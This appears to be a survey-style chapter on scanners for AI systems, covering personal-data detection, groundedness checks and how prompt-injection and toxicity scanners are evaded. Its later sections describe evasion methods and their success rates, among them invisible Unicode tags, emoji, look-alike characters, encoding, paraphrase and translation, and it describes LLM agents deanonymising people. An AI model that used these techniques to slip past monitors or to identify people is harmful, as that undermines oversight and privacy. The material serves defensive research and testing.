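A toxicity scanner can give one verdict on a whole message, but a personal-data scanner has to find the exact characters to hide, and a groundedness scanner has to compare an answer with other documents. Annotators disagree about personal data as well as toxicity, even though finding a card number looks more objective than judging whether a message is toxic. In one comparison, a scanner's recall was 92% with one set of labels and 24% with another.

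### Patterns, checksums and context words

Many kinds of personal data have a fixed format. A US Social Security number has nine digits in groups of three, two and four, and an email address has an @ sign followed by a domain. A regular expression can find either one in almost any sentence. Card numbers are harder to identify because a simple pattern for them also matches a 16-digit order number.

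A checksum removes most of these false alarms. Card issuers choose the last digit so that the whole number passes the Luhn check, which works like this:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is above 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled and undoubled. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

In 4111 1111 1111 1111, a standard number for testing payment systems, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s. The other eight 1s stay as they are:

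sum = 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30

The number passes because 30 is a multiple of 10. A random string of digits passes one time in ten, so the check removes about 90% of the false alarms that random numbers of the right length would cause.

Changing any single digit of a valid card number makes it fail the Luhn check. If a customer mistypes one digit of a 16-digit number, a scanner that requires numbers to pass the check will miss it and let the 15 correct digits through. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, describe a Cisco scanner that flags anything the text presents as a card number, including partial numbers, and leaves checksums to a later step. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) points out that card numbers have 12 to 19 digits, so a scanner that expects one fixed format will miss some.

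Context words help when the format is ambiguous. A scanner can raise a number's score if "card" or "payment" appears nearby. Hsu and Berlin's labelling rules exclude even the test card number when it is described as an order number. Email addresses don't need context words. The list of context words has to cover every language users write in.

### Finding names and hiding what the scanner finds

No pattern can describe people's names, so scanners use named-entity models. Most are encoders like the ones in injection scanners, but they label every token instead of the whole passage. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with eight categories of personal data and secrets. Each category has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of an item and for a single-token item. One more label covers everything else, for a total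 of 33. In "Call Ben Morgan today", "Ben" would begin a name and "Morgan" would end it, if each word were one token. A final step picks the most plausible sequence of labels, so that a name can't end before it begins.

Models in the GLiNER family take the category names as part of their input, so an operator can add a category such as "patient number" without retraining the model. But popular versions process these names again with every text, which takes longer as the descriptions become more detailed. An operator can also prompt a general language model to list all the personal data in a text.

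Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source toolkit, combines patterns with a named-entity model from spaCy, a language-processing library. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) found that Presidio gives every entity from spaCy the same score, 0.85. Raising Presidio's score threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore affects only pattern matches, and raising it above 0.85 would discard every entity that spaCy found.

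Once a scanner finds an item, Presidio can replace it with a placeholder, mask its characters or hash it into a code, according to *SurrogateShield* (2026). A placeholder is simple, but a model may lose track of who did what if every person in an email becomes "person". The application can instead substitute a made-up value of the same type, such as a different name. The text then still reads naturally, and the application can restore the real name in the answer if it keeps a record of the substitutions. *SurrogateShield* also notes that when a scanner runs as a cloud service, the provider receives the text that the operator wanted to keep private.

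### Accuracy by type of data

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested Presidio, spaCy alone and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones, which had typos, missing punctuation, abbreviations or a mix of languages. The table shows recall for each type of data.

| Type of data | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
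| Person | 0.967 | 0.951 | 0.733 | 0.777 |
| Location | 0.725 | 0.457 | 0.938 | 0.471 |
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| Phone number | 0.800 | 0.763 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IP address | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.863 |
| Social Security number | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Card number | 0.900 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.543 |

Presidio's patterns work well for rigid formats and less well for phone and card numbers, which people write in many ways. On messy text, its overall precision was 0.744, compared with 0.920 for Qwen. One reason for the difference is that Presidio found every date of birth, but more than half of the items it flagged as dates of birth were something else, such as ordinary numbers.

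The figures for locations and for Qwen's card numbers overstate the risk of a leak. Qwen often labelled card numbers as Social Security numbers and included city names in longer street addresses. Zafar and Nowaczyk count both as misses, but an application that redacts everything the scanner flags would still hide the data. Many of the cities were also invented, so they could not have been in the scanners' training data, and recall for real cities might be higher.

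A wrong label matters when an application handles types of personal data differently. For example, if an application blocks tax numbers but only logs phone numbers, confusing the two is a failure. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) therefore scores Presidio in two ways, once requiring the correct type and once counting any item that Presidio masks. Presidio reliably found email addresses, often missed locations, and flagged too many dates.

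Since the scanners make different mistakes, Zafar and Nowaczyk suggest running all three and merging the results. Merging would raise recall, because an item leaks only if every scanner misses it. But it would also combine the false alarms of all three and be as slow as the slowest scanner.

Presidio does much worse on tests with many types of data. On *PIIBench* (2026), which combines ten datasets, its precision was 0.15 and its recall 0.13. Presidio also trailed in *CAPID* (2026), which reports that the toolkit covers fewer types than its test includes. But Presidio has a pattern for card numbers and still missed all 23 in PIIBench, possibly because the numbers were made up. Nine out of ten random numbers fail the Luhn check, so a scanner that applies it would ignore those.

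### Three results for the same scanner

SPY is a set of synthetic legal questions and medical consultations. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, used it to compare their company's scanner with four others. These are the results for the legal texts:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GLiNER2-PII | 0.354 | 0.722 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.250 | 0.640 |
| NVIDIA's GLiNER-PII | 0.374 | 0.431 |
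| Knowledgator's GLiNER-PII | 0.398 | 0.372 |
| GLiNER Multi PII | 0.522 | 0.308 |

Every scanner has low precision, partly because SPY labels only the author's own data. If a patient mentions her doctor's name, flagging it counts as a false positive. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) therefore reports only recall on SPY.

Even recall depends on how the tester counts. Zaratiana and colleagues counted an item as found only if its type and its first and last characters were all correct, and they measured a recall of 0.640 for Privacy Filter on the legal texts. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, also required exact boundaries but got 0.814 on a larger sample. De Bourcy and colleagues counted tokens, which gives partial credit for finding half of an address, and reported 0.795 for SPY as a whole. The number of characters of personal data left visible matters most for an operator who plans to redact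 text, but none of these figures measures it directly.

Uppala also compared Privacy Filter with GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. On SPY's medical texts, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.702 and Privacy Filter had 0.464. On AI4Privacy, a synthetic dataset full of identifiers, Privacy Filter scored 0.855, GPT-4o 0.543 and Presidio 0.431. Training a scanner on local data can matter more than choosing the best ready-made one. An ordinary multilingual encoder overtook Privacy Filter on AI4Privacy after training on 500 labelled examples, and on the medical texts after about 1,000.

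### Disputed labels

Hsu and Berlin argue that many labels in AI4Privacy are wrong, or at least unhelpful. For example, the dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. They wrote detailed definitions for 12 types of data and had GPT-5 Mini relabel the dataset. For five types, including card and passport numbers, 59% to 86% of the items labelled in either the original dataset or GPT-5 Mini's version had only the original label.

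The difference is mostly due to context. A word naming the type of data appeared in 54.2% of the texts where both sets of labels agreed, but in 0.24% of those with only the original label. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputes and agreed with the new labels in about 70% of cases, so a sizeable share remains debatable.

Hsu and Berlin then set each scanner's threshold so that it wrongly flagged each type of data in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Under the new labels, recall on AI4Privacy was:

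| Type of data | Cisco's scanner | NVIDIA's GLiNER-PII | GLiNER2-PII | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| Phone number | 0.904 | 0.808 | 0.935 | 0.948 |
| Card number | 0.976 | 0.685 | 0.568 | not compared |
| Passport number | 0.967 | not compared | 0.825 | not compared |
| Social Security number | 0.923 | 0.494 | not compared | not compared |
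| Tax number | 0.854 | 0.637 | 0.395 | not compared |

Under the original labels, recall for Social Security numbers was only 0.237 for Cisco's scanner and 0.126 for NVIDIA's, although neither scanner's output had changed. The new labels favour Cisco's scanner, because Hsu and Berlin trained it on text labelled the same way. But it also had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons under the original labels, compared with 11 under the new ones.

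The 0.1% limit applies to each type separately, so with 12 types, up to 1.2% of harmless conversations could trigger at least one false alarm. Another difficulty is that some personal data isn't really a disclosure. According to *REDACT* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with 51 types of data in 25 languages, no earlier public benchmark recorded whether each detail was real, hypothetical or already redacted.

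### Accuracy by language

Hsu and Berlin compared scanners in eight languages on card, Social Security and tax numbers that both sets of labels included. Cisco's scanner and NVIDIA's both missed far more in Hindi and Telugu than in English:

| Recall | English | German | Italian | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.653 | 0.654 |
| NVIDIA's GLiNER-PII | 0.655 | 0.615 | 0.875 | 0.411 | 0.506 |

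Numbers look much the same in most languages, so the words around them probably cause much of this gap. In one Hindi example, NVIDIA's scanner found an income tax number but labelled it a bank routing code.

Presidio needs a separate spaCy model for each language. Uppala tested it with matching models on customer-support messages, and its F1 was 0.430 in English and 0.366 in Spanish. Privacy Filter scored 0.596 in English and 0.645 in Spanish. In de Bourcy and colleagues' own synthetic tests, Privacy Filter had a recall of 0.931 in Portuguese. In Hausa, its recall was 0.801 and its precision was 0.720.

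Uppala also found that Privacy Filter had an F1 below 0.04 on people's names in Ukrainian and Persian. This is weak evidence of how it performs on customer messages, because the test used general text from outside the privacy field, and OpenAI trained the scanner to flag only the names of private individuals.

Combining pattern matching with a language model can help detect personal data where training data is scarce. Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this combination for 13 regions whose languages have few resources, in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*. They report a weighted F1 82% higher than that of fine-tuned named-entity models and 17% higher than that of language models alone.

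### Misspelled, reformatted and spelled-out data

People often write personal data in unusual ways without trying to evade anything, such as adding an extension to a phone number or spelling out the symbols in an email address to avoid spam. Presidio's patterns missed both in Zafar and Nowaczyk's tests. Typos were the hardest kind of messy text for spaCy and Presidio, with F1 scores of 0.522 and 0.659 respectively. Qwen scored 0.869, probably because language models are trained on plenty of misspelled text. But 14 of Qwen's answers on the messy texts were too badly formatted for the software to read, so the scanner found nothing in those cases.

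De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on data that they had deliberately made harder to recognise:

| Change to the data | Examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spacing | 270 | 0.699 | 0.631 |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 0.715 | 0.674 |
| Letters replaced by phonetic-alphabet words | 115 | 0.273 | 0.694 |
| Line breaks inside the item | 219 | 0.453 | 0.812 |
| Similar-looking characters or emoji | 247 | 0.824 | 0.907 |
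| Words or brackets in place of symbols | 85 | 0.561 | 0.976 |

The scanner nearly always found addresses whose symbols were written as words, which Presidio's patterns can't match. Unusual spacing was the most effective disguise, and the scanner missed roughly a third of the data disguised this way. Precision also fell, often because the scanner mistook fragments for names. For instance, the phonetic alphabet contains several real first names. These figures aren't evasion rates, because there is no result for the same items in their normal form.

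Scanners can miss the same personal data when the context words around it are moved or removed. De Bourcy and colleagues put a phrase such as "my home landline number" before the number, put it after the number or left it out. Recall for phone numbers was 0.919 with the phrase before, 0.574 with it after and 0.318 without it. Privacy Filter was also less reliable when a message first gave a code word for an account number and revealed the number much later.

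An operator can undo some of these changes before scanning, for example by removing odd spacing and converting number words to digits. Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend collecting missed items from real traffic, adding patterns or training examples for them, and rerunning all the older tests to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

### Identification from context

Even a scanner that found every name and number would miss other clues to a person's identity. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The complaint contains none of the usual personal data, but GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is known for this traffic manoeuvre.

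Researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled details such as age, income and location by hand. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the details. The researchers then used a commercial Microsoft tool to remove names, places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from about 86%.

The tool worked best when the writer had stated the detail openly. The researchers rated how hard each detail was for a person to work out. Anonymisation cut GPT-4's accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest details, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, because those texts contained few words for the tool to remove.

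Later experiments went beyond guessing someone's city and tried to identify the person. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used language models with web search to link six of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific published works. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, revisited a well-known case in which researchers had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named people. With the least information available, AI agents identified 79.2% of the people, while an older matching method identified 56.0%.

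Identifications made from real interviews are hard to verify, so Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews for *AgentDoxx*. They based the interviews on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, and removed names and other direct identifiers. The best models with web search named the right person in about 48% of the interviews. Three models did so in 15% to 28% without search, using information from their training data.

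Wen and Li ran Presidio on 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 model configurations had already identified the interviewee. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, since few names were left to remove. The configurations' average success rate fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one still identified the interviewee in 122 of the 143 interviews (85.3%). The people in this test had a public presence online, so the rates would probably be lower for most users.

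Higher recall wouldn't solve the problem, because the clues are ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a date. Wen and Li also trained a small model to find risky phrases, using records of what the attacking models had searched for. Redacting those phrases lowered the average success rate to 35.1%. Replacing true details with false ones lowered it to 34.2%, but made the interviews inaccurate, and some models dismissed the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

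### How groundedness scanners work

A groundedness scanner typically works in four steps. Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer, "You can return the kettle within 60 days, and return postage is free."

1. The scanner splits the answer into claims, here one about the deadline and one about postage.
2. It finds the passages in the source documents that are most relevant to each claim.
3. It judges whether a passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is.
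4. It combines the scores for the claims into a verdict on the answer.

One reasonable way to combine the scores is:

claim score = highest support score among the passages

answer score = lowest claim score in the answer

A claim needs only one supporting passage, but an answer is trustworthy only if all its claims are supported, so the answer gets the score of its lowest-scoring claim. If the claim about the deadline scores 0.05 and the one about postage 0.90, the answer scores 0.05. Averaging would give 0.475, and in a longer answer, many correct claims could keep the average high despite a false one. Unlike the other scanners, this one flags an answer when its score is low.

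Taking the highest score fails when a claim depends on two passages. One passage might set a limit of 30 days and another might double it for purchases in December. Neither passage alone supports a 60-day limit, so the scanner would wrongly flag a correct answer about a December purchase. *Verify with Caution* (2025) explains that several smaller scanners have to split long documents to fit their input limit.

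### Accuracy of groundedness scanners

Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of supported claims that the scanner passes:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

If 90% of claims are supported, a scanner that passes everything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

*MiniCheck* (2024) uses this measure to test a family of small scanners that check a claim against a document. Its test collection, LLM-AggreFact, combines human-labelled datasets of claims and sources. Tuning the threshold made little difference because most scanners give scores near 0 or 1. An operator may therefore find it hard to reduce missed claims by accepting more false alarms.

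The largest MiniCheck model, with 7 billion parameters, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4% over 11 datasets in a comparison in *HalluGuard* (2025). The average hides a wide range:

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy of MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|
| REVEAL | 88.0% |
| LFQA | 86.7% |
| RAGTruth | 84.0% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 65.5% |
| ExpertQA | 59.2% |

On ExpertQA, the scanner was only about nine points better than chance. Even the average could mean many false alarms. Suppose the scanner catches 77.4% of unsupported claims and passes 77.4% of supported ones. If one claim in ten is unsupported, its precision is about 28%. If its errors were independent, it would also flag 72% of answers whose five claims are all supported (1 − 0.774⁵). The earlier estimate of 91% precision assumed a false-positive rate of 1%, far lower than these results suggest.

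RAGTruth consists of answers that several language models wrote from given source texts, with human labels for unsupported content. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used it to test a scanner that runs the answer through a second model and applies a simple classifier to that model's activations. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.879 and 0.894. Summarization was the hardest task, with areas of 0.770 to 0.838, and readers are also least likely to notice unsupported claims in summaries.

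The overall figure is partly due to mixing tasks. Some tasks in RAGTruth produce more unsupported answers than others, so a scanner can score higher just by recognising the task. When the researchers calculated the area for each task separately and averaged the results, it fell from 0.894 to 0.859. F1 also depended heavily on how often the writing model made mistakes. It was 0.763 overall, but about 0.40 for two models that produced unsupported content in only about 10% of their answers. The researchers add that the training and test data follow the same annotation rules, so the classifier may have learned those rules instead of groundedness.

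### Rewording a claim

A groundedness scanner should give two sentences with the same meaning the same verdict, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. The scanner may learn that supported claims tend to repeat words from the source. It could then pass "refunds take 30 days", which nearly copies the source policy, but flag "you'll have your money back in 30 days". It could also pass a false claim that repeats most of the policy's wording but changes one number.

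In *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in training. They gave the scanner several paraphrases of each claim, limited how far its verdicts on them could differ, and required those verdicts to match the original claim's label. Their scanners beat MiniCheck and two others on standard benchmarks. This suggests that the extra training helps, but it doesn't show how often rewording still changes a verdict. Measuring that would require rewording the same claims and counting the changed verdicts.

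### Grounded but false

A groundedness scanner treats the source documents as correct. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) formally distinguishes between evidential support and truth, since evidence can support a false claim.

Suppose someone gains access to the shop's policy page and changes the refund period from 30 days to 60. A customer asks about refunds, the assistant retrieves the page and answers "60 days", and the scanner compares this with the page:

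| Answer | Actual policy | Tampered page | Scanner's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 days | 60 days | supported, passes |
| 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | unsupported, flagged |

The scanner passes the false answer and would flag the true one, and a more accurate scanner would do this more reliably. An injection scanner probably wouldn't help, because the altered page contains no instructions, only a wrong number. The shop would have to protect the page, for example by restricting who can edit it and comparing it with a copy the attacker can't change.

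## Evasion by altered characters, encoding, paraphrase and length

Most of the tests described so far used text that nobody had altered to evade a scanner. One weakness an attacker can exploit by altering text is that the scanner and the model may interpret it differently. The model has usually been trained on far more text, so it may be able to interpret disguised spelling, encoded text or a language that the scanner can't. It can also process a whole document at once, while many scanners process it in short segments.

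The other weakness is that scanners rely partly on surface cues, which can change while the meaning stays the same. In the earlier toy classifier, replacing "ignore" with "disregard" would lower the score of a text with all three trigger words from 0.85 to 0.43. Swapping one letter of "ignore" for a look-alike from another alphabet would have the same effect, because the classifier would no longer recognise the word.

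### Twenty alterations against six scanners

Hackett and colleagues tested six scanners on 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks, altering the text in 20 ways. Twelve of these methods change characters, for example by adding accents or inserting invisible characters. The other eight replace or misspell the words that most influence the scanner's result. Most of the researchers work at Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems.

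The table compares the share of unaltered attacks that each scanner missed with its average evasion rates:

| Scanner | Injections: unaltered | Characters changed | Words changed | Jailbreaks: unaltered | Characters changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% | 10% | 60% | 13% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% | 1% | 51% | 24% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
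| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 3% | 0% | 73% | 13% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 15% | 0% | 92% | 36% |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | not tested | not tested | not tested | 13% | 73% | 65% |

The results for Meta's and Vijil's scanners are the easiest to interpret, because both caught almost every unaltered attack. They missed most injections after character changes but few after word changes. Protect AI's second version showed the opposite pattern, letting through 20% of injections after character changes and 68% after word changes. An average over all 20 methods would not show this difference.

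Azure Prompt Shield, Microsoft's commercial scanner, missed about 41% of injections in their original form, 72% after character changes and 63% after word changes. Hackett and colleagues measured only evasion, and they don't state whether they excluded attacks that the scanner had missed in their original form. If they included them, the alterations explain only part of the 72% and 63%. Word changes hardly affected the scanner's detection of jailbreaks. It missed 8 of the 78 originals and an average of about 10 after word changes.

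Even this comparison is approximate, because the miss rates for unaltered injections seem to come from a larger set. Prompt Guard's 99.85% detection rate matches 649 out of 650 prompts, but no whole number of prompts out of 476 gives that rate.

Success rates varied as much between methods as between scanners. Hiding text in emoji got every prompt past every scanner, and hiding it in invisible Unicode tag characters worked for 90% of injections and 82% of jailbreaks. Look-alike characters, accents, zero-width characters and two similar changes had average success rates between 44% and 76%. Deleting random letters worked for only 27% of injections and 8% of jailbreaks.

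These evasion rates can be much higher than the attack success rate. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) found that, without tools or a hint about how to decode the text, language models almost never followed instructions written in invisible characters. The disguises that fool scanners most reliably may therefore have almost no effect on an ordinary chatbot. An agent that can run code is at greater risk because it can decode the characters.

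Word changes can also spoil an attack. In one example that Hackett and colleagues present as successful, a request for "sensitive" information becomes a request for "specific" information, which is no longer clearly an attack. They checked some of the altered prompts themselves but call for more rigorous tests of whether such prompts still work.

Azure Prompt Shield returns a verdict without a score, so an attacker can't easily tell which words affect the verdict. Hackett and colleagues ranked the words with Protect AI's second scanner, which anyone can download and which returns a score, then used this ranking to attack Azure's scanner. For injections, the average evasion rate across the eight word-level methods rose from 63.8% to 70.0%. Seven methods improved, by up to 10 percentage points, and one got slightly worse. For jailbreaks, the most any method gained was three more prompts out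 of 78 that evaded detection. Hiding the score therefore offers limited protection when an open scanner relies on similar words.

These results all describe old products. Hackett and colleagues reported the weaknesses to vendors between February 2024 and April 2025. Meta has since replaced Prompt Guard with a version that splits text into tokens differently, partly to resist inserted spaces. Protect AI no longer maintains its scanners. Nobody seems to have published a retest of the same six products, so their current evasion rates are unknown.

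### Normalizing characters

The obvious defence against altered characters is to change them back before scanning. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines a procedure called NFKC normalization. It replaces variants of a character, such as the full-width letters used alongside Chinese and Japanese text, with the ordinary form. The word "tea" shows what it can and can't do:

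| Version of "tea" | Character numbers | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | U+0074, U+0065, U+0061 | tea |
| Full-width letters: ｔｅａ | U+FF54, U+FF45, U+FF41 | tea, in ordinary letters |
| Cyrillic е and а: tеа | U+0074, U+0435, U+0430 | unchanged |
| Zero-width space after the t | U+0074, U+200B, U+0065, U+0061 | unchanged |

Unicode's NFKC normalization converts the full-width "ｔ" to "t", but it leaves the Cyrillic "е" unchanged because that is a separate letter that only looks like the Latin one. Merging the two would corrupt ordinary Russian text. A scanner therefore needs a separate table for look-alikes. It also needs a step to remove invisible characters.

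*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured the benefit of both steps on nine detectors of AI-written text, which are confused by the same character changes as injection scanners. Removing zero-width characters restored 97% of documents exactly. It also cut the share of human-written texts that one detector flagged as AI-written from 98.5% to 1.0%.

A table of 47 look-alike characters restored detection to 86% to 104% of its normal level. Recovery was less reliable, at 16% to 91%, for an attack that also replaced words, because the table can't restore the original words. Replacing each run of spaces with a single space undid most of the harm from extra spacing.

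Unicode's own, longer list of look-alikes corrected 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short table. But it failed to restore detection, and four of the nine detectors flagged more unaltered human-written text as AI-written. The likely reason is that the full list also changes characters that people use normally.

Removing every invisible character can also damage legitimate text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* points out that some Indian scripts and many combined emoji need zero-width joiners. It recommends looking for the specific patterns that attackers use to encode text and removing Unicode tag characters before they reach the model.

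In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in web content, normalization mainly reduced attacks that used zero-width characters. It added less than 0.5% to the system's response time. It could still miss look-alike characters in code blocks, which software often leaves unchanged because altering a character can break a program.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the original and the normalized text and raising an alert if normalization removes suspicious characters. An operator can then detect the attempt to hide instructions as well as the instructions themselves. The paper also suggests testing whether the scanner's tokenizer and the model's handle unusual characters the same way. Giving the normalized text to both the scanner and the model would further reduce the difference between what each one reads, but it would sometimes change what a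 user wrote.

### Encoded text and page formats

Encoding replaces the whole text, and normalization doesn't reverse it. Base64, which represents data using 64 common characters, turns "tea" into "dGVh", which NFKC leaves unchanged because all four characters are ordinary letters. Language models can often decode short Base64 strings, but a scanner that hasn't learned to do so can't assess the content.

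The usual remedy is to decode the text before scanning it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents, reports that its scanner catches look-alike characters, zero-width characters, full-width letters and text in six languages besides English. The scanner misses instructions in Base64 or URL encoding unless another program decodes them first. An attacker can also encode the text more than once, which the paper didn't test. A scanner would then have to keep decoding until the text stops changing and check every version along the way.

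Decoding works best for encodings the developer expected. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested an output scanner meant to stop an agent based on GPT-4o from leaking a secret string. Without the scanner, the string leaked in 56.7% of trials. A scanner that looked for the exact string lowered this only to 50.0%, because the attacks made the model write the string in a different form. An improved scanner converted several of these forms back to the original text before searching. Leaks in the expected forms fell to zero, but 33% of attempts still succeeded with a form the developer had held back as a test.

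Sometimes the application changes the text. Browser agents may read a web page as HTML, simplified Markdown, an accessibility tree (the structure that screen readers use) or a screenshot. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted 38,675 pages with injections, most of which had appeared on real websites, into all four formats and checked that the injection remained complete each time.

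The format still affected detection. GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model prompted to act as a scanner, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best text format. It caught 87.7% when a detection in any of the three text formats counted. In Markdown, detection fell by only 4.2 points for explicit requests to ignore earlier instructions, but by 13.7 to 15.9 points for three other kinds of attack. In a separate test, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, had an F1 of 0.784 in its best text format and 0.375 on screenshots.

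Developers should at least test a scanner on the format their agent reads. Scanning several formats catches more attacks, but it costs more and combines the false alarms from all of them. GPT-OSS flagged 15% to 35% of clean pages, depending on the format.

### Paraphrase

An attacker can also change the wording and leave the characters and format alone. No decoder can undo this, because the result is ordinary text.

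A small test in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) shows how much a good score can depend on wording. The paper's scanner had an F1 of 1.000 on its first test. The second test used 50 business documents, 30 of them containing injections paraphrased to match the tone of the surrounding text. The scanner caught 22 of the 30 and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. It found every attempt to steal data, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only three of six attempts to override instructions and one of six to extract the system prompt. The overall drop is large, but the rates for each type of attack are very uncertain because each is based on only six examples.

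*Confidently Wrong* used an automatic paraphraser to rewrite injections as harmless-sounding prose. This raised the miss rates of Protect AI's and Meta's scanners to nearly 100%, although only some of the rewritten attacks still worked on a language model. According to the paper, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 reacts more to harmful content than to the presence of an instruction, so it gives a politely worded injection a score near zero even when no other text surrounds it.

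A change in wording can also make an attack easier to catch. The same paper added a line addressed to the scanner itself to about 210 attacks. A general language model prompted to act as a scanner missed 81% of them, up from 71%. But the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed only 4%, down from 56%, probably because the added line looks like an injection. Running both scanners would probably catch most attacks of this kind.

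Paraphrasing the input before classifying it may help defend against evasion by removing wording that the attacker chose carefully. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested this on language models that classify hate speech and toxic comments. In ten of eleven tests, the classifier caught less than 9% of the evasive texts after paraphrasing, and in the other it caught 36%. The defence fails when the paraphrase makes an abusive comment milder, as models trained to avoid abusive language often do, and the classifier passes it as harmless.

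Training on paraphrased attacks may work better, but a scanner can learn to detect phrasing typical of the program that wrote the paraphrases. A fair test would use attacks reworded by people or by a different model, and checked to make sure they still work.

### Translation

Translation changes nearly every word, so it might seem an even more effective disguise. The measured effect depends heavily on the scanner. Oblakov and colleagues ran 15 scanners on the same 4,417 injections in English and Russian:

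| Scanner | Detected in English | Detected in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 66% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 71% | 60% |
| SingGuard, 2 billion | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 83% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 73% | 89% |

Five of the 15 scanners caught fewer attacks in Russian and ten caught more. One of the ten was Oblakov and colleagues' own scanner, which had been trained on part of the Russian set. The test contains no harmless text, so some scanners may have scored higher in Russian because they flag more Russian text in general. Russian also has plenty of training data, and the results for Swahili and Telugu described earlier suggest that less common languages are harder for scanners.

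The model has to understand the translation too, and its refusals may be weaker or stronger in the new language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared harmful requests in ten languages. Of 61 model configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. These results concern the models' refusals, not scanners, but they mean translation doesn't always help the attacker.

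In a quarter of the real web pages that Chen and colleagues studied, the injection shared no language with the page around it. Most of these were English injections on pages in other languages, and an operator who scans only for attacks in the page's own language could miss them.

The main countermeasure is training in more languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a scanner intended to cover 100 languages after training on 13. Its developers grouped similar languages, chose one or two from each group that had plenty of data, and translated the training texts into them. An operator could instead translate incoming text into English and use an English scanner, but a poor translation might hide an attack or make harmless text look suspicious.

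### Toxicity scanners and the cost of retraining

Altered spelling was a problem for toxicity scanners well before language models became popular. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues showed that misspelling abusive words or putting punctuation inside them could sharply lower the toxicity score Perspective gave a comment, while leaving the insult readable. They also found that Perspective gave high scores to some harmless sentences that negated an insult.

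Current scanners are more robust than earlier ones, but altered text can still evade them. Oblakov and colleagues tested 15 scanners for harmful content on Russian requests before and after eight alterations. Twelve of the scanners missed more harmful requests after alteration. The miss rate rose from 8% to 15% for the largest Qwen3Guard and from 12% to 31% for the smallest YuFeng-XGuard.

The three Llama Guard models missed fewer harmful requests when the text was altered. Llama Guard 4's miss rate fell from 38% to 16%, but its false-positive rate rose from 7% to 24%. It may have treated strange spelling as a sign of harm. The harmless requests in the two tests weren't identical, which could also explain part of the rise in false positives.

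Results for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the researchers' own scanner, show how much the type of alteration matters. Each row uses about 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests:

| Alteration | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | In training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 5.3% | yes |
| All lower case | 4.6% | 3.3% | no |
| All capitals | 7.0% | 17.3% | no |
| Russian in Latin letters | 8.1% | 13.1% | yes |
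| Inserted symbols | 9.9% | 8.4% | yes |
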